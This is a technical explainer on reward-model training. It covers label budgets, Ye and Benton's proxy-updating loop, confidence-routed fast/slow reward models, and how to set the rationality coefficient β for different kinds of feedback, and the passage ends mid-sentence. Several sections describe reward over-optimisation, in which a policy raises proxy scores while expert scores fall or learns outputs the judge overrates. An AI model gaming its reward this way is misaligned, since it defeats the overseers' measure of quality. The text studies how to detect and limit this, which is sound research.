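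The GPT-4o-mini result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions and its fine-tuning service may include other optimisations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides better support. It describes fine-tuning models on labels they generated themselves, selected for coherence with one another. On three tasks, including reward modelling, this matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdsourced human labels. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet against a reward model made this way. On average, the assistant matched a counterpart trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

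This only works for knowledge the model has. A large model has probably learned what counts as a valid proof, but it may have learned little about how patients at one hospital like to receive bad news. The labels would have to supply that information, and ten would not be enough. Mallen and Belrose's tests were also too noisy to measure accuracy above 99%, so it is unclear how many careful labels a developer needs for very high reliability.

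### Fresh expert judgements during training

A fixed purchase of labels has a further problem in reinforcement learning, where the system's outputs change as it trains. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks with no objective check, on which experts can judge well but can't judge more than a small share of the outputs. A cheaper model, the proxy, does most of the judging. The loop has four steps:

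1. Train the system against the proxy's scores.
2. Stop when over-optimisation begins, meaning that the proxy's scores keep rising while the expert's fall.
3. Collect fresh expert critiques of what the system now produces.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then resume training.

Ye and Benton tried this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for an AI-safety research proposal. The "expert" was a stronger language model (Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans), which wrote a detailed critique and then scored the work out of 100. The proxy started as a copy of the model being trained.

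They measured success as a share of the gain over the untrained model that came from training directly on the expert's scores. That training took on the order of 100,000 judged outputs and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training against the proxy without updating it, and using the expert only to choose when to stop, achieved 8% of that gain for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points).

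One version of the loop updates the proxy by rewriting its instructions. A strong model reads ten outputs with the expert's critiques and writes a marking rubric. The procedure generates several rubrics, compares their scores with the expert's on 800 to 960 outputs, and averages the scores from the three that match best. Every 50 training steps, the expert makes 100 new judgements to check whether the expert's score has started to fall. Training needs to stop in time because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In this version, the expert spends most of their time on judgements that test the proxy and very little on the critiques used to write its rubrics.

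The other version fine-tunes the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole critique and score. It collects new critiques at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for over-optimisation, because the fine-tuned proxies were more robust during training.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% of the gap | 39% |
| Rubric loop | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
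| Fine-tuning loop, smaller purchase | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning loop, larger purchase | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For Haiku, the rubric loop did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. The fine-tuning loop succeeded, but even its smallest version used 3,000 expert critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. Fine-tuning the story proxy on only a few critiques made it agree with the expert less than before. Imitating somebody's taste in fiction took thousands of labels, whereas ten were enough for exam questions.

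The form of the expert's judgements mattered as much as their number. When Ye and Benton trained a story proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the larger purchase, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps after every update. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both. So a developer who pays an expert to read something for an hour and then records only "A is better than B" discards most of the information the expert could have provided, and giving that label more weight in the loss can't recover it.

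It also helped to include critiques of more recent stories. In one test, Ye and Benton retrained the story-writing model from the beginning with each successive version of the proxy. The first proxy, based only on critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not recover the full gap, but the second and third, which were also based on critiques of later stories, did. This is the paper's best evidence for collecting critiques over time.

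The main caveat is that no human expert took part. Human experts disagree with one another, get tired and may not write usable critiques at this rate. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

### Reasoning only when the quick judgement is uncertain

Both approaches so far use careful judgements to train a model. A third makes a careful judgement only when a particular pair of answers looks hard. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built a reward model that can judge quickly or carefully. It reads a question with two answers and gives a verdict, A or B, in its first token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step). If the verdict looks uncertain, a one-word trigger added to the prompt makes the same model reason at length and judge again.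 With an 8-billion-parameter model, the quick verdict took 0.12 seconds and the reasoned one took 27 seconds.

Wu and colleagues first trained the model to give a quick verdict, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They then trained its reasoning by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the correct verdict.

The routing rule uses two measures of confidence. The first is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to A and to B:

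C₁ = |P(A) − P(B)|

The threshold for the 8-billion model was 0.642. If A and B take all the probability, that corresponds to a split of about 82 to 18. The second measure concerns every other token the model might have produced. It takes the 20 most likely ones and averages the negative logarithm of their probabilities:

C₂ = average of −log P(token)

A low C₂ means the model assigned some probability to tokens that aren't verdicts, which Wu and colleagues treat as a sign of confusion. Each threshold is the measure's mean over the training examples where the quick verdict was correct.

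According to the paper, the model reasons only when both measures are below their thresholds. That rule would trigger reasoning less often than either measure alone, and so save more tokens. But combining the measures saved the least on all three benchmarks. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, it saved 39%, compared with 58% for the first measure alone and 43% for the second. Unless the single-measure tests used different thresholds, the stated rule can't have produced these results. They fit a more cautious rule, in which the model reasons when either measure is low.

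| 8-billion model | Always quick | Always reasoning | Routed | Tokens saved by routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench (subtle errors, misleading style) | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench (hard problems with right answers) | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 6.2% |
| Average | 77.6% | 84.2% | 84.3% | 22.5% |

Routing kept essentially all of the accuracy that reasoning adds and cut the average time per case by 27%. It saved little time on the hardest benchmark, where fewer than one pair in ten was clear enough for a quick verdict.

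Two other groups obtained similar results. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a reward model that uses its own confidence to decide when to reason. It averaged 76.8% without reasoning, 82.9% with reasoning every time and 81.1% when reasoning selectively, which is about 70% of the gain. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent uncertain pairs to a separate, more expensive model. This did significantly better than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random, and it also improved the results when they used it to train a policy.

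### Confident mistakes

A router of this kind never sends a confident quick verdict for review, even when the verdict is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that 5,687 of 14,632 pairs got only a quick verdict, and that 214 of those verdicts were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected 64 of the 214. The router sent the other 1,459 correctable errors to reasoning, so it caught 95.8% of all correctable errors. (This rate is approximate because figures elsewhere in the paper add up to 1,803 correctable errors, not 1,523.) If the same number of pairs had skipped reasoning at random, about 590 correctable errors would have gone uncorrected.

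On a fixed benchmark, 64 errors in 14,632 (0.44%) hardly matter. They matter more in training, because the policy drifts towards overrated answers, and a confident but mistaken verdict never triggers the reasoning that might have caught the mistake. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that confident errors can bypass review, but they tested only on fixed benchmarks, so nobody knows how quickly the error rate would grow in training.

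Reasoning also introduces errors. In 860 pairs the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was overthinking. The pattern resembles the results of the human experiments, in which deliberation helped most when it brought in relevant facts. Reasoning raised the score of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the model from 66.8% to 77.0% on JudgeBench's reasoning problems, but lowered it from 63.6% to 58.0% on the knowledge questions, perhaps because thinking for longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

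Wu and colleagues take the 860 pairs as a sign that better routing could achieve much more. A perfect router, which always picked the correct verdict when there was one, would score 90.3% on JudgeBench instead of 73.0%. Much of that gap may come from lucky guesses. The quick verdict is wrong on about 35% of JudgeBench pairs and the reasoned one on about 28%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9.9% of pairs, and they are both wrong on 9.7%. With only two options, a judge that is guessing will often be right where the other is wrong, and a router can't predict which guesses will be right.

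### Choosing between a fixed split, fresh labels and routing

A fixed split is the simplest of the three to manage and suits a task that stays the same, such as sorting a known kind of document. The developer can estimate the split from a small trial and place one order. For a policy in training, the evidence favours buying labels as training proceeds. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the reward model and the policy as comparisons arrived, and matched conventional training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Their method also chose which comparisons to ask for and changed the training signal, so the saving can't be attributed to timing alone. They expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold at a million labels, but that extrapolates far beyond these results.

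Choosing which items get careful judgement helped a great deal in routing and slightly, at one budget, for Mallen and Belrose. Ye and Benton tried giving the expert the outputs on which the proxy's own scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither method improved the rubrics over a random choice. The results probably differ because a router uses the careful judgement to decide the same pair that prompted it. A careful label used for training has to improve judgements of other outputs, and training on a strange borderline case may do little to improve judgements of ordinary ones.

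A developer can also combine the two approaches. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had people label a small set of comparisons under a strict protocol, using a search engine to check factual claims and running code to test it. In each of eight rounds, the team found the human-labelled pairs that their reward model predicted wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs for each. Language models then labelled the new pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. During these rounds the reward model trained only on the machine labels. The team used the human labels to choose which pairs to add, to guide the language models' labelling and to decide which version of the reward model to keep. After a further automatic stage, they trained on 26 million pairs, and their 8-billion-parameter model beat every earlier open reward model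 on all seven benchmarks they used.

Wu and colleagues' router gets its careful judgements by giving the same model more time, whereas Mallen and Belrose used correct answers and Ye and Benton used the opinion of a stronger model. The model's own reasoning would have left 150 of the 214 confident mistakes uncorrected. A developer who uses a router could therefore send a random sample of the quick judge's confident verdicts to an outside expert, much as Ye and Benton used 100 expert judgements at a time to check their proxy. At the benchmark error rate, 100 confident verdicts would contain about four mistakes, and the model's own reasoning would correct one of them. If the number of mistakes rose during training, the policy would probably have learned to produce something that the quick judge overrates.

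## Setting a noise level for each kind of feedback

The quick and careful labels in those experiments mostly answered the same question, so a developer could put them into one training set. Other kinds of feedback are harder to combine. For example, one person writes out the answer they wanted, another picks the better of two answers, and a supervisor stops the system halfway through a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed treating each of these as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends to choose one with a high reward.

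### Feedback as a choice among options

In this model, the probability that a person makes the choice c is

P(c) = exp(β × reward of c) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

where β is the rationality coefficient. With two options the formula reduces to σ(β × d), the Bradley–Terry model with a β in it.

To use the formula, the developer has to list the options the person could have chosen and match each one to something the AI system does, because only the system's behaviour has a reward. For example, the developer can match pressing an off button to the robot standing still from that moment on.

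| Feedback | Options | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on show | The chosen output has the higher reward |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | Few alternatives have a much higher reward |
| Switching off | Off, or letting the robot carry on | Stopping is better than what was coming |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | The behaviour was better or worse than the person expected |
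| Correction by hand | Every push the person could have given | The corrected movement is better than the other possible ones |

A developer supplies the options in a comparison, but for most other feedback has to guess what options the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. To show what a good guess adds, they give the example of a robot told "Do not go into the water". The robot could comply by never moving, but somebody who wanted that would have told it to stay still.

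The row on reward and punishment is relevant to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished behaviour according to how it compared with their expectations. If chatbot users do the same, someone who has come to expect excellent answers may give a thumbs-down to a better answer than one that gets a thumbs-up from a newcomer.

To combine several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities, with a separate set of options and a separate β for each signal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses, so a developer who accepts this model doesn't need to add loss weights. The multiplication assumes that the signals' errors are independent once the reward is fixed. This assumption would fail if an annotator gave a hasty first answer and then stuck to it.

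In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) used this principle to learn from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. They present their method as a way to avoid balancing the losses by hand, and found that learning from several types of feedback together worked better than learning from one. But their formulas for comparisons and demonstrations still contain a β, so a developer who drops the loss weights still has to decide how reliable each source is.

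β can be thought of as the inverse of the noise in an annotator's judgements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models the annotator's impression of each answer as its true value plus a random error from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The annotator picks whichever answer seems better. This produces exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities, with β equal to 1 divided by the scale of the error, so an annotator whose impressions are twice as noisy has half the β.

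### How β differs from a loss weight

As in the earlier example of 73 votes out of 100, changing β changes the score gap that a set of votes implies, while multiplying every loss by a constant does not. If 80% of annotators prefer answer A, the gap is

d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / β = 1.39 / β

which is 1.39 at β = 1 and 0.69 at β = 2.

A loss weight and β also affect single comparisons differently. With β in the formula, the gradient of one comparison's loss with respect to the score gap has size β × (1 − σ(β × d)), where d is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The table compares this with a loss weight of 2.

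| Lead of the chosen answer | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 1, loss weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (the scores contradict the choice) | 0.37 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 (the scores agree with the choice) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Doubling β and doubling the loss weight have the same effect at the start of training, when the scores are equal. Once the chosen answer is two points ahead, a comparison with β = 2 has almost no further effect on the scores, while one with a loss weight of 2 still has twice the effect of an ordinary comparison. A reliable judge's choice is good evidence that the chosen answer is better, but not that it is much better, because a reliable judge can detect a small difference in quality.

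### Measuring β with known rewards

Most systems leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring β is worthwhile. In their simulations, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the unknown reward was four numbers, one for each colour. The robot learned from demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, and emergency stops, where a person looks at a planned route and picks where it should end.

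The researchers measured β in a calibration phase, during which the robot was given the reward that the simulated person was trying to maximise, so β was the only unknown in the formula. They asked for feedback five times on each of four rewards and took the β that made those 20 responses most probable. The estimates were off by about 0.05 on average. The robot then had to infer a new reward from five pieces of feedback.

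Ghosal and colleagues scored the result by regret, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would if it knew the reward and 1 if it does no better than moving at random. When the simulated errors were random and followed the formula, the fitted β did about as well as the true one. The default β of 1 did much worse when people were very unreliable.

They also simulated systematic errors:

- Myopia, where a person gives too little weight to later rewards.
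- Extremal bias, where the best moment of a route counts for too much.
- Optimism or pessimism, where a person misjudges how likely good and bad outcomes are.

Fitting β helped with myopia and extremal bias. In a test that combined the two, it reduced regret from 0.37 with the default to 0.11. A robot with an exact model of the biases reached 0.05. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 means little, but in other tests the exact model often did much better than the fitted β.

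Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best-fitting value varied from one reward to another, so a β fitted on the calibration rewards did not transfer to a new one. At some levels of optimism, the choices fitted every candidate reward about equally badly. The choice formula cannot represent errors that consistently go in one direction, and lowering β only makes the robot treat everything the person does as less reliable.

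Asking for a different kind of feedback can sometimes avoid a bias that changing β would not fix. For example, someone who misjudges where a robot will slide will be poor at demonstrating a route but may be good at comparing two finished ones.

In the user study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which they could see on the screen. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rewards and tested the robot on the fifth, using each reward as the test once, for 35 trials in all. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the robot keep sliding if the participant pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

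| What the robot learned from | p-value for fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Whichever the robot chose to ask for | 0.0001 |

Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made no clear difference for comparisons, where participants were already close to optimal. It helped most when the robot could choose what to ask for, because the robot could then learn to stop requesting demonstrations from people who were bad at them. The p-values (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none) may be too small, because the 35 trials came from only seven people and trials from the same person tend to be similar.

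The study also compared quick feedback with considered feedback, although that wasn't its purpose. Participants gave demonstrations under time pressure but made comparisons without it, so the results can't separate the effect of the kind of feedback on reliability from the effect of time pressure.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

In the simulations, assuming too high a β hurt the robot badly, while assuming too low a β hardly raised its regret. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with three propositions:

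1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is a best fit to the feedback whatever β the robot assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the robot becomes in its estimate.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The claim about people who never make mistakes is too strong. Suppose somebody correctly prefers A, the true gap is 1, and the robot is also considering a reward with a gap of 3. At β = 1 the choice has a probability of 73% under the true reward and 95% under the other, so the other fits better. (The published proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula.)

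A weaker claim is true and is enough for the argument. A correct choice between two options has a probability of at least 50% under the true reward, so no rival reward can fit it more than twice as well. There is no such limit for a mistaken choice. If the person picks an option that is worse by 1 point, that choice has a probability of 27% under the true reward at β = 1, but only 0.7% at β = 5.

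In the following example, a person's real β is 1 and A is truly better by 1 point, so they choose A 73% of the time. The table shows the loss of the true reward under different assumed values of β.

| Assumed β | Loss when the person is right | Loss when the person is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 1.35 |

A reward that scores both options equally has a loss of 0.69. If β is five times too low, the true reward still has a lower loss than this, and more data will make the difference clearer. If β is five times too high, the true reward has a much higher loss, because a few mistakes add more to the loss than all the correct choices do.

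Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when no accurate estimate of β is available. This advice needs care in language-model training. In their study, all the candidate rewards had the same overall size, so a low β could only make the robot less certain. An ordinary reward model has no such limit on its scores, so halving β for all the data doubles every gap between them. If the developer then keeps the same penalty for drifting from the starting system, the larger scores will outweigh more of that penalty and the policy will drift further. Even in the gridworld, underestimating β made the inferred rewards less accurate, though the robot behaved about as well.

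### When comparisons beat demonstrations

A demonstration seems to carry more information than a comparison, because the person picks one behaviour out of everything possible rather than the better of two. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, it was best to ask for demonstrations early on and comparisons later, to fine-tune the reward. Language models are usually trained in the same order, first on written answers and then on comparisons.

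Ghosal and colleagues found that which kinds of feedback are more informative depends on how reliable people are. They calculated how much the robot would learn, on average, from each kind if people had the same β for all of them. Demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β.

An invented example shows why. A robot has 100 possible routes and needs to learn whether people like or dislike red tiles. The first route is worth 1 point to someone who likes red and −1 to someone who dislikes it. The second has the reverse values, and the other 98 are worth 0 to everyone. At β = 10, someone who likes red demonstrates the first route 99.6% of the time. At β = 1, they do so less than 3% of the time, because there are 98 neutral routes and each is only a little less attractive. The robot learns nothing about red from a neutral route. If it instead asks the same person to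 compare the first two routes, they choose correctly 88% of the time, even at β = 1.

The comparison works because the robot has already removed the useless options, which is possible only when it is clear what to ask about. If only one of fifty colours mattered, most comparisons would concern the wrong colour, whereas one careful demonstration could reveal the right one. Demonstrations therefore suit skilled people when the developer knows little, and comparisons suit error-prone people once the developer knows what is in doubt. Annotators' β is probably also higher for comparisons, because comparing is usually easier than writing, and this strengthens the case for using comparisons at that later stage.

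A wrong β can do harm when the robot chooses which kind of feedback to ask for, or when it decides how much to trust the answers. In one simulation, people had a β of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the robot assumed 1 for both. Most of the harm came from asking for the wrong kind of feedback. In another, the robot assumed 10 when the true values ranged from 0.1 to 1, and most of the harm came from trusting the answers too much.

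### Separating β from the scale of the reward

Outside a calibration phase, nobody knows the reward, which makes β hard to estimate because choices depend only on β × d. If 80% of people prefer A, then β = 1 with d = 1.39 and β = 2 with d = 0.69 both fit perfectly. Collecting more votes makes the 80% figure more precise but doesn't help distinguish between the two.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues more generally that behaviour can't reveal a reward without some assumption about how the person gets from reward to behaviour. In an extreme case, reversing the sign of every reward in the choice formula and setting β to −1 predicts exactly the same choices as the original rewards with β at 1. Developers rule this out by requiring β to be positive, which relies on the sensible assumption that people don't reliably choose what they like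 least.

The scale of the reward doesn't matter for many purposes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) counts a preference model as identifiable if unlimited data would reveal a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Doubling every reward meets this standard because the best behaviour stays the same. In RLHF, doubling would matter only through the penalty for drifting, and the developer can adjust that penalty's strength, τ. A wrong β is therefore fairly harmless if it is the same for everybody.

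The ratio of one source's β to another's matters more, and the developer can estimate it if two groups judge the same outputs. For example, if 80% of users and 94% of experts prefer A, the implied values of β × d are 1.39 and about 2.75. Assuming both groups share the same reward, d is the same for both, so the experts' β is about twice the users'. The developer can work out the two groups' relative influence this way without fixing the scale.

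The calculation's weak point is its assumption that everyone shares the same reward. Users may split 80–20 because a fifth of them want something different, and the calculation would treat their preferences as errors. It would also give experts more influence simply because they have similar tastes.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) sidesteps estimation by assuming that the developer knows each person's β in advance. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, call this unrealistic and estimate β from preference data, but they too assume that all the teachers share one reward. They point out that in three well-known RLHF projects, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, and the projects still modelled everyone as a single person with one level of noise. (Estimating a reliability for each individual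 annotator raises further problems.)

To find β itself, a developer needs something that fixes the size of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration does this by telling people what to maximise. This works in a grid of coloured tiles, where the reward can be shown on screen, but not for a task like writing a letter of condolence, where it can't. People may also make different mistakes when they follow stated rules than when they report their own taste. Ghosal and colleagues describe how to obtain β in practice as an open question.

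*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that choices between gambles with known odds can also reveal both β and the values of the outcomes, provided the gambles are varied enough. Suppose the worst answer is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and an annotator chooses between a middling answer for certain and a gamble that gives either the best or the worst. If the annotator is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of giving the best answer, the middling answer is worth 0.7. If they take the gamble 80% of the time when that chance is 90%, the gamble is worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 more than the middling answer, so β = 1.39 / 0.2 ≈ 6.9.

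Using lotteries to measure how strongly people prefer something depends on their treating a 70% chance as worth 70% of the prize, and psychologists have long known that they often don't. Setting every annotator's worst answer to 0 and best to 1 also assumes, without measuring it, that everyone cares equally about the outcome, which is a decision about whose preferences count. Response time may also indicate how strongly people prefer something, and unlike a lottery it requires no extra questions.

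### An AI judge that sets β for each comparison

A single β for each kind of feedback still treats a careful comparison and a careless one alike. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate β for each comparison, according to whether a language model labels the person's choice as cognitively biased. One of its examples is the Linda problem. After reading that Linda is a politically active philosophy graduate, most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

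The judge gives each chosen answer a number D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to reflect a bias, and

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β drops around it. In the larger experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β was 0.95 at D = 0.3 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. In practice this is close to an on–off switch. Horter and colleagues describe β as a weight on the comparison, but in their training loss it sits inside the logistic function.

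The judge rates the choice as well as the question, so a person who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps a high β. Rating the choice was essential. On the smaller of two datasets, a version that scored only the chosen answer got 54.6% of answers right, while one that scored only whether the question was likely to provoke a bias got 9.4%, no better than ordinary training.

Horter and colleagues used simulated annotators instead of people. They took two sets of questions designed to trigger biases, paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one, and had the simulated annotators prefer the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a language model. The smaller dataset, BRU, had 205 questions, and the larger, CogBias, had about 29,000 covering 29 biases.

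| Correct answers | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, same β for every comparison | about 2% | 9–10% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the language model got 42.4% of the CogBias questions right. The CogBias result is much stronger than the BRU result. The BRU figure is about what guessing between two answers would achieve, and with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. When the larger experiment was repeated with a different model, Qwen3-8B, the method raised the score from 45.8% to 60.0%. It did not significantly lower scores on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

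Ordinary training gave roughly the same poor result whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The argument about scale implies this, because a constant β only stretches or shrinks the scores.

Varying β between choices can make the fitted scores favour the minority's answer. For example, one question might have three biased choices and one correct one. With β at 1 for all four, the biased answer scores 1.1 points higher. With β at 0.05 for the biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, the correct answer scores about 2.6 points higher.

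Nearly all of the information in this experiment came from the judge. In a version where the simulated annotators chose the correct and the biased answer equally often, their choices did not indicate which was right, and ordinary training scored 47.9%. With β set by the judge, the model scored 82.7%, close to the judge's 82.2% accuracy at identifying the more biased answer in a pair. When three choices in four were biased, the result fell to 67.6%. A developer with this dataset would probably have done better by discarding the annotators' choices and training on the judge's verdicts. Real comparisons contain more useful information than these, so the test does not show how the method would perform on them.

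### If the judge shares the bias

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that language models pick up human biases from the writing and ratings they learn from. But they expect a model to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it. Their results give this some support, because the judge was a small model from the same family as the one that got only 42.4% right before training.

Results varied widely between biases. The judge was more than 85% accurate on 21 of the 29, and on each of these the trained model improved on ordinary training by over 80 percentage points. On the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most one point. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the method had worked and miss the biases on which it had barely helped.

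In Horter and colleagues' experiment, a useless judge did not make results worse. They find this reassuring, but ordinary training was already getting only about 2% of answers right, so results could hardly have got worse. They also tested the effect of the judge's mistakes by adding random noise to its scores, and found that the adjustments to β still did more good than harm when the judge's accuracy had fallen from 83% to 57%. This noise averaged zero, so the test doesn't cover a judge that shares the annotators' bias and errs in one direction every time.

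If such a judge reversed its verdicts on the question with three biased choices and one correct one, the biased choices would get a β of 0.95 and the correct one would get 0.05. The biased answer would then end up about 4.9 points ahead, compared with 1.1 points without any correction.

To guard against this, the researchers labelled 20 examples of each bias in CogBias and reversed the judge's scores on any bias where they consistently pointed the wrong way. This works only if somebody knows the right answers and which bias each comparison might involve, and ordinary preference data includes neither. With only 20 examples, a judge that is right 60% of the time on some bias also has about a one-in-eight chance of getting fewer than half of them right, and a developer who reversed its scores on that evidence would make a weak judge harmful.

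Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where one answer is a logical mistake, but less so for a preference such as wanting a reward now instead of later, which they also mention among the biases that can distort feedback. A low β would reduce the influence of people who chose the immediate reward because they failed to think ahead, but also of people who thought about it and still want the reward now.

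## Response time: when a quick answer should count for more

The estimates of β in the last section used only what people chose, but how long they took to choose is also informative. When people compare two options at their own pace, a fast choice tends to indicate a strong preference, while a slow one tends to mean that the options were nearly tied. A developer who gives every quick comparison a low weight, assuming it was careless, may be discounting the comparisons that people felt most strongly about.

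In the 2018 Oxford and Ought experiment, the researchers set how long people had to answer. When people instead decide for themselves when to answer, their response time depends on both how easy they find the question and how careful they are. A quick answer could mean that the person found the question easy, which is a reason to count it for more, or that they were careless, which is a reason to count it for less. To tell these apart, a developer needs a model of how people choose.

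### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists usually describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of it to train reward models. Suppose somebody is choosing between answers A and B:

1. The evidence starts at zero, favouring neither answer.
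2. It drifts at an average rate v, the difference between A's value and B's value to this person. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way.
3. If the evidence reaches +b, the person chooses A. If it reaches −b, they choose B.
4. The response time is the time the evidence took to get there.

The boundary b represents caution, because a person with a high b waits for more evidence. If A is the better answer for this person, so that v is positive, then

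accuracy = σ(2bv)

mean time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

where accuracy is the chance of choosing the answer they value more, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When v is 0, the mean time is b².

The accuracy formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of v and a rationality coefficient of β = 2b. A more cautious person therefore has a higher β, but takes longer to answer.

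| Person and question | v | b | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caution, no preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary caution, weak preference | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| Ordinary caution, strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| Ordinary caution, very strong preference | 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| High caution, weak preference | 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 1.93 |
| High caution, strong preference | 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

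Response time alone doesn't measure reliability. A person of ordinary caution answering an easy question (v = 2, b = 1) and a careful person answering a harder one (v = 1, b = 2) are both 98.2% accurate, but the careful person takes four times as long. Conversely, a person of ordinary caution with no preference and a careful person with a strong one both take 1.00 on average, although the first chooses at random and the second is almost never wrong.

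In the table, a quick answer indicates a strong preference when caution is fixed, and a less reliable judge when the preference is fixed. With caution at 1, mean time falls from 1.00 to 0.25 as the preference grows. With the preference at 1, lowering caution from 2 to 1 reduces mean time from 1.93 to 0.76 and accuracy from 98.2% to 88.1%. Comparing one annotator's times across questions holds caution roughly fixed. Comparing several annotators on the same questions comes closer to holding the preference fixed, if they have similar tastes.

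The model also implies that the choice and the response time are independent once v and b are fixed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) relies on this result. If the same person answered the same question many times, their quick answers would be exactly as likely to be right as their slow ones. According to this model, a developer who deletes an annotator's fastest answers as probable slips would mostly be deleting answers to easy questions.

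### What time adds to a choice

Response times are most useful when nearly everybody makes the same choice. With b = 1, a person makes about one mistake in 56 choices at v = 2, and about one in 3,000 at v = 4. Twenty choices at each value of v would probably contain no mistakes, so a developer couldn't tell from the choices alone which preference was stronger. But the mean response time is about half as long at v = 4, and timing those twenty choices would usually reveal the difference.

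Times can also separate β from the scale of the reward, which choices alone cannot do. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then tanh(bv), and dividing it by the mean time gives v/b. In the two cases with an accuracy of 98.2%, the average choice is 0.964, so

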